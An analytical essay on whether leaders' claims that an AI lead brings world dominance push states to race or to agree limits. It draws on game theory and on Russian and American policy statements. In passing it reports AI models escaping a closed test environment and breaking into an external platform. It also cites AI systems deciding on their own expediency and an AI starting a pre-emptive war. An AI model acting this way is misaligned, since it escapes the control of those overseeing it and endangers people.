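# Leaders' claims that AI brings world dominance, and whether they give countries a reason to agree on limits

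## The claim, the question and the basic games

The dominance claim is that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will gain lasting power over the others. National leaders have made it since 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Donald Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's line as one sign of a belief, now widespread in the United States, that a race with China is already under way.

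An AI race is a contest in which countries or companies speed up AI development because they fear that others will overtake them. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world has an obvious reason to race. It may also have a reason to call the race off, because if it can't be sure of winning, it might prefer that nobody wins. The question is whether believing the dominance claim pushes leaders to race or to agree to limit AI.

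### The argument for an agreement

The case for an agreement has four steps.

1. A lead in AI brings dominance over other states.
2. Each state may lose the race.
3. Each state therefore gains from a binding limit on all of them.
4. The parties can check that everyone keeps to the limit.

Supporters of racing accept the first half of this argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind their view. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. The second is that whoever alone controls AGI gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival. The third is that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is already racing or soon will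 be. None of these assumptions conflicts with steps 1 and 2. The disagreement is over whether a limit would help and whether countries would keep to it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 for an American lead, disputes step 4. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thought a party could too easily break out and reach superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, before the others responded. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him alongside Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who also objects to step 3 because a state that has kept its promise could not retaliate once a rival switches its system on. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a moratorium (a halt to a defined kind of AI development) would "hand an enormous advantage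 to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that this remark was about a halt by the United States alone, so it does not count against step 3, which concerns a limit on everyone.

The argument depends more than it seems to on step 2, that each state may lose. A government certain of victory gains nothing from a limit unless victory is itself dangerous. Victory could be dangerous because of loss of control: AI systems acting outside human direction in a way people cannot correct, which would hurt the winner too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) show in *The Manhattan Trap* why this danger alone may not persuade a government to hold back. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one instead, and it counts Chinese dominance as no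 better than loss of control. A government that puts survival first will then build, because 10 is less than 20. But if a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, holding back would be safer.

Step 1 also has critics, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A government that rejects it expects little from winning, so it has less reason to race. But it also has less to fear from a rival's victory, so that fear gives it less reason to want a limit.

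### What it means to lead

Leaders rarely say what a country has to lead in. It could be the best models, the most compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), the most talented researchers, the widest adoption across the economy or the most effective military use. A country can have the most capable model and still adopt AI more slowly than its rival. Roussel and colleagues combine compute, research progress and national income into a single "capability gap", which is convenient for modelling but hides the differences between them.

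Katzke and Futerman do separate them. If AI spreads gradually, as earlier industrial technologies did, they expect a state to gain by using it widely rather than by inventing it, and they expect rivals to stay roughly equal in military power. They think only a sudden leap, large enough to undermine a nuclear power's ability to strike back, would give a decisive military advantage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, also gives the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt what the first one built. The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine capability as a ladder on which a country at rung 30 might dominate one at rung 15 but not one at rung 29.

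The definition of leading in AI also determines what an agreement would have to cover. A cap on large training runs restrains the best models, but it doesn't limit adoption or armies' use of existing models.

### Forms of agreement

"Agreement" covers undertakings of very different weight.

| Form | What the parties undertake | What they need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | To meet and exchange views | Nothing |
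| Incident hotline | To warn each other of accidents and dangerous behaviour by AI systems | Little beyond whether someone answers |
| Shared testing standards | To test powerful systems for the same dangers | That the tests took place and the results are honest |
| Cap on development | Not to build systems above a stated size or ability | Large data centres and what runs in them |
| Moratorium | To halt a defined kind of development altogether | The same, and that no secret project exists |
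| Joint control | To place the most advanced work under an international body | That nobody does such work outside it |

Governments can sign the items at the top without giving up anything they value, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would accept the items at the bottom. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the parties could verify a strict limit for long, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety.

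Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about checking compliance. They note that monitoring often fails because an inspection good enough to catch cheating also exposes military secrets. They think this problem would prevent any control of AI in general but not a ban on superintelligence projects, because those should be easy to tell apart from civilian work. That assumption is doubtful where the same companies use the same data centres to train commercial models and pursue superintelligence.

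### Three games

Whether any of these agreements would last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Game theory studies such choices by reducing them to players, options and payoffs. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop.

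In the tables below, countries A and B each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to a thought experiment from the 1950s, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells. Two captured partners in crime can each betray the other or stay silent. Betrayal pays whatever the other does, so both betray, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. With numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for AI, it looks like this:

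| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Promises do not help, because a country that believes the other's promise does best by breaking its own. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties that reduce the payoff for racing while the other holds back from 4 to below 3.

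In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described another way out. Players who meet repeatedly can risk cooperating, especially if they split one large bargain into small ones and check each time whether the other side has kept its word. If the dominance claim is true, this would not work, because the winner would gain lasting power and the loser would get no second round.

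Now lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2 and leave everything else as it was.

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. In the stag hunt, which Jervis took from Rousseau, men who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A now does best by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 2), and still does best by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). The two equilibria are that both hold back or both race, and both countries prefer the first. Only doubt about the other side keeps them from holding back, so inspection can lead to restraint by removing that doubt, which it could not do in the prisoner's dilemma.

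*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that racing alone is worth less than it first appears because a country may lose control of what it builds. If racing alone is worth 4 to a country that keeps control and −6 to one that loses it, a one-in-five chance of losing control brings the average down to 2. A disaster would hit both countries, so the risk also lowers the payoffs in the other cells where someone races. If the chance of disaster is the same in each of those cells, the order of their payoffs does not change. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

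Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust game in more steps. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate after all. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. This last change matters most. Without it, a country whose rival holds back would get 3 whether it raced or not, so it would risk nothing by racing.

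Even in a trust game, with the numbers in the table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Now suppose A believes the dominance claim, so that being left behind is worth −10 to it instead of 0. A should then hold back only if it is at least 92 percent sure that B will. Jervis made the same point about hunters: a man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. The forum post is still right that fear of losing, however great, never turns a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

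For the third game, go back to the prisoner's dilemma and change a different number, the payoff when both race, from 1 to −1.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game, a country that is sure its rival will race does better to yield (0 against −1). The equilibria are the two cells where one side races and the other yields, so each tries to convince the other that it will never yield. A shared danger therefore may not bring restraint. Jervis warned that making conflict more harmful can help cooperation but can also give the bolder side something to threaten with.

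The facts about AI fit several of these games, and which one applies depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games. The matching was deliberately generous, and each risk fitted three games on average. Abraham and colleagues find that countries tend to accelerate when they think the gains from being first exceed the risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks exceed the gains. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues more starkly that nobody can stop alone while the others race, unless the racers come to see that the race is suicidal and not winnable.

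### The security dilemma

Two countries can both want restraint and still end up racing. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that strong also threatened German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. AI creates a similar problem because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it can improve a country's cyber defences but is also a potent tool for breaking into other people's systems.

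Planners in this position easily forget that restraint is an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway, and concluded that Britain should build one, without considering the case in which neither did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear a similar outcome in AI, where a country that races for safety may persuade its rival to start racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it far from clear that China was racing to superintelligence, but they thought American talk of a race might lead it to do so. Leaders can also make the opposite error. Jervis recalls that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the danger of provoking an insecure Germany that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

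### How to read a leader's statement

When a leader says that AI will decide who rules, he may believe it. He may also be sending a signal to rivals, and its effect depends on the game. In chicken, a vow to win is meant to make the other side swerve. In a trust game it does damage, and Jervis advises leaders to play down what they would gain by exploiting the other side and to stress the gains from cooperation. Or the statement may be an appeal for money and support at home. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying around the race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated a foreign threat. The words alone seldom show which reading is right, so it is better to look at what governments do. American conduct has been mixed. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has let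 Nvidia's H200 go to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that second place means subjection would be unlikely to do this. Promises of restraint deserve the same caution. Katzke and Futerman count a public pledge as a weak commitment because it risks only the speaker's credibility, which matters little when a state thinks its survival is at stake.

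## Putin: the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world"

### The lesson of September 2017

Vladimir Putin made the remark to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised lesson he held in Yaroslavl about choosing a profession. More than a million pupils were due to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening words in English. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had much more effective technology, so Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies. The fields he recommended included space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but not AI, which he came to later in the session.

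He then spoke only a few sentences about AI. He called it the future of all mankind, with huge opportunities and threats that are hard to foresee. He then said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In the translation in AP's *Putin* (2017), he added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. The American news site GantNews quotes him as saying that no one "pair of hands" should hold it. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the world, as it already shared nuclear technology.

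The full passage is a prediction followed by a warning. The promise at the end is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only if Russia leads. It also compares sharing AI to sharing nuclear technology, but Russia shares power stations and their fuel, not warheads. A country that shared AI on those terms would gain customers and keep the capabilities that made it dominant.

Putin did not explain how a lead in AI would let a country rule others. He came closest when he made a forecast about war, which AAP's *Putin* (2017) reports from the same session. He said that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender". Russia has since fought a long war in Ukraine in which both armies use huge numbers of drones, and neither has surrendered.

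### How the world heard it

Headlines included Putin's prediction but omitted his warning about monopoly. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, wrote in *Fortune* that Putin had called control of AI crucial to global power. AP reported the warning but changed the prediction slightly in its opening sentence, writing that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" will dominate the world, where Putin had spoken of a leader. A breakthrough suggests the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman consider decisive, whereas a leader may be only slightly ahead.

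The best-known reply came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI. Three days later, he wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win. Competition between nations could lead to war even if Putin is wrong, as long as several governments believe him and act on it.

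### From monopoly to sovereignty

In the following years Putin said less about who might rule the world and more about what Russia needed. He speaks every year at AI Journey, a conference run by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's main AI developers. *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Man must control the machines"), on consult-cct.ru, prints part of his 2020 speech, in which he called AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward. He again compared it with nuclear energy, saying that the danger of either, including in military hands, depends on how carefully people use it.

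By November 2024 the message to pupils had changed from 2017, when they heard that nobody should own AI alone. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes a lesson for grades 8 to 11 that officials built around a recent Putin speech, the first time they had changed course materials mid-term to follow one. Pupils were to study his claim that AI is "impossible to ban" and his call for Russia to build a "sovereign" AI, meaning one that Russians build and run under Russian law so that no foreigner can shape it or switch it off.

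Бурков reports in *Искусственный интеллект в России, международный форсайт, Альянс БРИКС по развитию ИИ* that Putin also announced an AI alliance within BRICS, the group of states that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The alliance is meant to develop AI, and the plan does not include restricting it.

### Autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 Putin told the Valdai Club, an annual foreign-policy meeting, that the world should work out rules for AI in good time and in the interest of all humanity (Ильина, 2026, *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ*). He called AI a tool and said that the final decision must stay with a human. He cited estimates that an AI system has about 5 trillion connections and the human cerebral cortex about 1,000 trillion. By the same estimates, the brain runs on 20 watts, while AI needs the output of a power station.

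Another part of the speech fits poorly with the idea that AI is merely a tool. Российская газета's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026) quotes him on cases, both civilian and military, in which AI had already made decisions based on its own sense of what was expedient. He expected algorithms to take on increasing responsibility. This comes close to a warning about loss of control, but he did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He said that technical progress cannot be stopped and that the question for states was how to protect their security and identity without falling behind. He did not specify what he meant by "rules", which could be anything from a hotline to a moratorium.

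Seven weeks later, he attended the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen. RT's *Путин заявил о готовности России делиться технологиями ИИ с участниками АТЭС* (2026) reports that he offered to share Russia's AI expertise with the other members, this time without the condition that Russia lead first. After a three-way meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on 19 November, he said that all three had broadly agreed to monitor certain uses of AI for security threats, according to RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026).

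The same day, Putin claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI because of its energy. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *普京：俄罗斯在人工智能领域具有全球优势* (2026), from the Chinese service of the state agency Sputnik, says he pointed to large oil and gas reserves, hydropower and renewables. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, but a country with spare power and few advanced chips has an advantage in only one of the things that AI requires.

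On 26 November, at AI Journey, Putin repeated his original claim. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reports that he warned that the countries leading in AI would become masters of the world, and recalled having said so ten years before, though it was a little over nine. "Master" translates *vlastelin*, the Russian word that translators rendered as "ruler" in 2017. A world with several masters would be much less frightening than a world with one, but the plural is weak evidence of what Putin meant, because Infox.ru paraphrases him and its headline mentions only one leading country.

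In the same speech, Putin seemed to contradict this. He said that having AI, even of the latest generation, no longer guarantees technological superiority, according to RT's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). To lead, he said, a country must also get people and autonomous systems to work together and reorganise its management, production and economy around them. The two statements are compatible if leading means using AI widely and well rather than owning the best model. That definition suits Russia because it moves the contest from frontier models, where Russia is weak, to adoption, where the result is still open.

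Putin was openly doubtful about frontier AI. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes him on the rising cost of the most advanced models and the giant computing centres they need. He thought their commercial success "most likely not guaranteed" and warned of the risk to the banks that finance them. His concern about the loans suggests that he did not expect the best model to decide who rules the world.

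He did seem to fear dependence on foreign suppliers. Sputnik reports him saying that Russia must not let someone "press a button" and make everything stop working. He also argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. Russians have some reason for the first worry, since Visa, Mastercard and many Western software companies suspended business there in 2022. The claim that a foreign supplier could cut Russia off is smaller than the one about ruling the world, and easier to believe, because switching off a service doesn't require superintelligence.

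### Russia's position

Russia is far behind the United States and China in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent in China, leaving about a tenth for all other countries together. The dataset is incomplete. The United States and its allies have also barred exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. Russia has its own large language models, chiefly Sberbank's GigaChat and those of the search company Yandex. In 2024, the British news company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries on a broader measure covering talent, investment and use.

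Russia's record at the United Nations fits awkwardly with Putin's call for rules. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The mild text affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. That same month, 166 countries supported a resolution that set up consultations on lethal autonomous weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Russian diplomats say that such questions belong in the existing expert talks in Geneva, so the votes are not proof that Russia rejects every rule. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia can block any proposal it dislikes there.

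### Why he says it

One explanation for Putin's warning against an AI monopoly is that Russia is unlikely to win the race. A country with little chance of winning has the most to gain from a rule that nobody may win, and it gives up nothing by warning against monopoly. The 2017 speech fits this explanation well, since Putin told the pupils that other countries had better technology just before he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI.

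His later conduct fits less well. If Russia wanted to hold back the leaders, it should favour a cap on the largest systems, which would restrict the United States and China long before it affected any Russian developer. Putin has argued nearly the opposite, opposing "excessive prohibitions" at AI Journey and saying that blocking technologies "just cannot be done", according to Sputnik. The offers to share, the BRICS alliance and the sovereign models are all ways to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology rather than by having everyone stop. Fear of another country's dominance has led him to want more AI in more countries, especially Russia.

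The other explanation is that he was urging Russians to put money and effort into AI. Both settings support this. In 2017 he was encouraging teenagers to take up technical careers, with large companies in the room. Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) appears alongside the business daily's other headlines from that evening, which reported that Putin had proposed that the state and private investors build data centres together, ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for AI, and called for more digitised data to train Russian models. He was speaking at a conference run by a bank that sells AI, and the line about masters of the world served as the reason to pay for these plans.

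This second reading explains more of what he has done, but it does not show that his fear is insincere, because a leader can exaggerate a danger to raise money and still believe in it. His requests mostly concerned electric power, data centres and wide adoption, and he treated the cost of the most advanced models as a barrier, so his appeal for investment was not a bid for first place.

The main obstacle Putin's position poses to an agreement is inspection. In November, according to Sputnik, he said that Russia must itself set the requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of its models. That would be hard to reconcile with shared testing standards, and harder still with foreign inspectors in Russian data centres. Russia has too little compute to defeat, by itself, a limit that the United States and China both kept. It might matter more later if it obtained enough chips to match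 its electricity supply and hosted projects that the other two had forbidden.

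## American leaders: AI dominance as national policy

### From slogan to executive order

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). Section 2 makes it American policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", and gives three reasons: national security, a competitive economy and people's well-being.

The rest of the order is mostly instructions to officials. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything the government had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe AI and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order does not define dominance or mention China or a race. Dominance could mean a large share of the world market or military supremacy, and other countries could accept the first much more easily than the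 second.

In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden too had told agencies to keep the United States ahead in AI and use it for defence, but also to help build international rules for it.

Vice-President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and that the most powerful systems would come from the United States and run on American chips (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the way to win was by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). The American Bazaar reported that he also accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance,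 propaganda and military intelligence, and said that Washington would block them.

Vance said "we need international regulatory regimes" that help AI grow rather than strangle it. The foreign rules he complained about were mostly European laws on online content and privacy. But he refused to sign the summit's closing statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The statement was a non-binding text in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, and China signed it.

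The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan itself describes more modest benefits from winning. According to the passage that Asia Times quotes, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

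This is a claim about adoption. If foreign companies and ministries build their services on American chips and models, they will follow American technical standards and find it expensive to switch. Microsoft held a similar position in office computers for decades and made a great deal of money, but it did not gain political control over its customers. So the plan contains a strong claim of dominance, in Trump's words at the front, and a weaker one that is easier to believe. The weaker claim gives a government good reason to subsidise exports, but much less reason to fear that coming second would be fatal.

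The plan also compares AI to the space race, which the United States won. The comparison doesn't fit the plan's conclusions very well. Landing on the moon in 1969 brought prestige but no lasting power over the Soviet Union, and both countries had signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from orbit, two years earlier. They raced and accepted a limit at the same time, though it helped that neither badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit.

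Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts more than 90 government actions in the plan, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The diplomatic part treats international bodies mainly as places where rivals gain influence. In it, the White House complains that many of these bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and it wants American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in them. The White House also promises research in the plan on how to understand and control AI systems, so from the start the administration was willing to fund domestic safety work even though it distrusted international rules.

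### Safety rules and the fear of coming second

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would largely give American companies free rein so that they could outpace Chinese rivals, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). This hands-off policy became harder to defend eighteen days later, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find flaws in software alarmed governments and banks.

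By May, Trump was ready to sign an order for the government to review the most advanced AI models before their release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that Trump said he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, added that much of Trump's political movement favours regulating AI, so the pressure to drop the order came from a narrower group than his voters.

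The retreat ended on 2 June, when Trump issued an order on AI security. Four days later he issued a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two documents as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance", although both are also presented as ways to speed up the adoption of AI. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Trump had made the same argument a month before, but he accepted that risk anyway. A government can therefore believe that the leader in AI takes everything and still restrict its own companies, at least when it sees an immediate danger.

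In July, OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the Oval Office, a Daily Signal reporter asked Trump about AI controls (*Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). Trump said the government was looking at them, but he did not want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He said that whoever "wins with AI" is "going to win", that the United States led China "by a lot", and that China had "virtually no controls".

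That last remark is wrong. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have required companies to register AI chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. A lead "by a lot" is also hard to reconcile with the fear of suddenly losing it. A country that is far ahead can spend some months on safety tests and keep its lead. If the lead is small, those months might erase it, but the country then has more reason to want an agreement.

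In September, three heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Коммерсантъ reports their appeal alongside Trump's view that AI will do more good than harm.

### The Shenzhen speech

Trump gave his broadest statement against regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, hours before he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. He said he was proud that the United States was the "world leader" in AI and called it the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution, according to Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had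 to manage very carefully. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything meant to "control and stifle SI", and that he would not allow it. He did not want to destroy the technology's "tremendous potential", he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. The journalists travelling with him sent out a shared account that had "robust", and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) and the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) both used that version. "Robust" would mean he was attacking strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while "globalist", a word he uses for international bodies that override national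 governments, would mean he was attacking only rules from outside. "Globalist" is more likely, since CBS News, Anadolu and Hürriyet Daily News all have it, and it suits the audience and fits better with the controls he had introduced at home.

Trump's sentence is also hard to interpret because it uses the initials SI. They stand for "super intelligence", which has been the administration's name for all AI since September, but researchers who propose to ban superintelligence mean something much narrower. Trump rules out a general system of international control over AI. Whether he would also refuse a treaty that banned only what those researchers mean by superintelligence is unclear from his sentence, and he may not have considered the question.

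CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on the channel in September, so "any form" did not cover everything a diplomat might call an agreement. IANS noted that the quotations from Shenzhen contained no new order, bill or rule to withdraw, and that a leader's remarks at APEC are not binding on anyone.

The speech nonetheless took a harder line than Vance's in Paris. Vance had asked for the right kind of international rules, whereas Trump left no room for any. He also changed his argument without saying so. In July he had rejected strict controls because China had none and would overtake the United States if it restricted itself. An international rule would restrict China too, so that reason should count in its favour. A government that rejects both domestic controls and international rules needs some further reason, such as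 doubt that China would comply or a wish to keep a lead that an equal limit would freeze or erode.

### Chips: holding the rival back

Besides building more, a government that wants to stay ahead in AI can use export controls to limit its rival's access to chips. The Biden administration began doing this on a large scale in October 2022, when it barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Trump has kept the controls but loosened them several times.

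A Chinese company that cannot import a chip under the controls can still rent time on one in Malaysia over the internet. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to Business Standard, its new rule requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before they supply customers there with advanced American chips.

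Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did much to shape the White House's approach to China, while supporters of a harder line in Congress pressed for stricter controls. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described a cabinet divided over how to handle American chips reaching China.

Both parties push in this direction. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of continuing to "give in" to China on export controls, in a speech published by Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump Folding To China*. A president who relaxes the controls can therefore expect attacks from the opposition as well as from his own side. That makes it harder to offer China chips, one of the few things Washington has to trade, in return for a promise of restraint.

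Export controls also limit AI development, but only in one country. They have an advantage over a treaty because they don't depend on China's consent or honesty. But because they don't need its consent, they offer China nothing in return. Chinese leaders have a strong incentive to get around the controls, by smuggling chips or making their own, and good reason to think that Washington wants to keep China permanently behind. This is another example of Jervis's security dilemma, since measures that American officials regard as protection can look like an attack to Chinese leaders.

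### Selling American AI abroad

The other half of the policy is to spread American systems abroad. *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (楊, 2026) describes the "SI Exports Program", through which Washington promotes American AI in South-East Asia, including the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei. The Philippine defence ministry has signed a $37 million contract with an American company, partly to help the two countries' forces work together more smoothly.

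This follows from the action plan's idea that the largest ecosystem sets the standards. The government is also using chip controls to deny access to compute, and some steps that help with that goal make it harder to win customers, or the reverse. Washington wants to sell more American AI in Malaysia, for example, but Malaysia is one of the five countries where it now requires licences for the chips. Each licence a Malaysian company has to wait for makes a Chinese supplier more attractive, as long as that supplier's product is good enough.

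### Voluntary commitments at home

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December 2026, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

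Within two months, the same president asked American companies to let auditors in and promised to block international regulation. These positions are consistent if he objects to who makes the rules. Putin takes much the same view when he insists that Russia must set the safety requirements for its own models.

An obvious weakness of the accord is that no law holds the companies to their promises. But Sacks had feared that voluntary steps would grow into something firmer, and fixed dates and outside auditors are a move in that direction. They could also make a later agreement between governments easier, because a government can't promise another anything about its own companies if it doesn't know what they are doing. Auditors would tell Washington some of what American companies are doing, but nothing about what happens in Chinese laboratories.

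### The case against an international limit

The administration has never set out its argument against a binding limit at length, but most of it can be pieced together from its leaders' statements. A limit restrains only the countries that comply. American companies work in the open, subject to courts and a free press, and their employees talk to journalists, so a breach would probably become public, while one in China might not. If China broke the limit undetected, the United States would have stopped while its rival continued, which is the worst outcome for the United States in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game.

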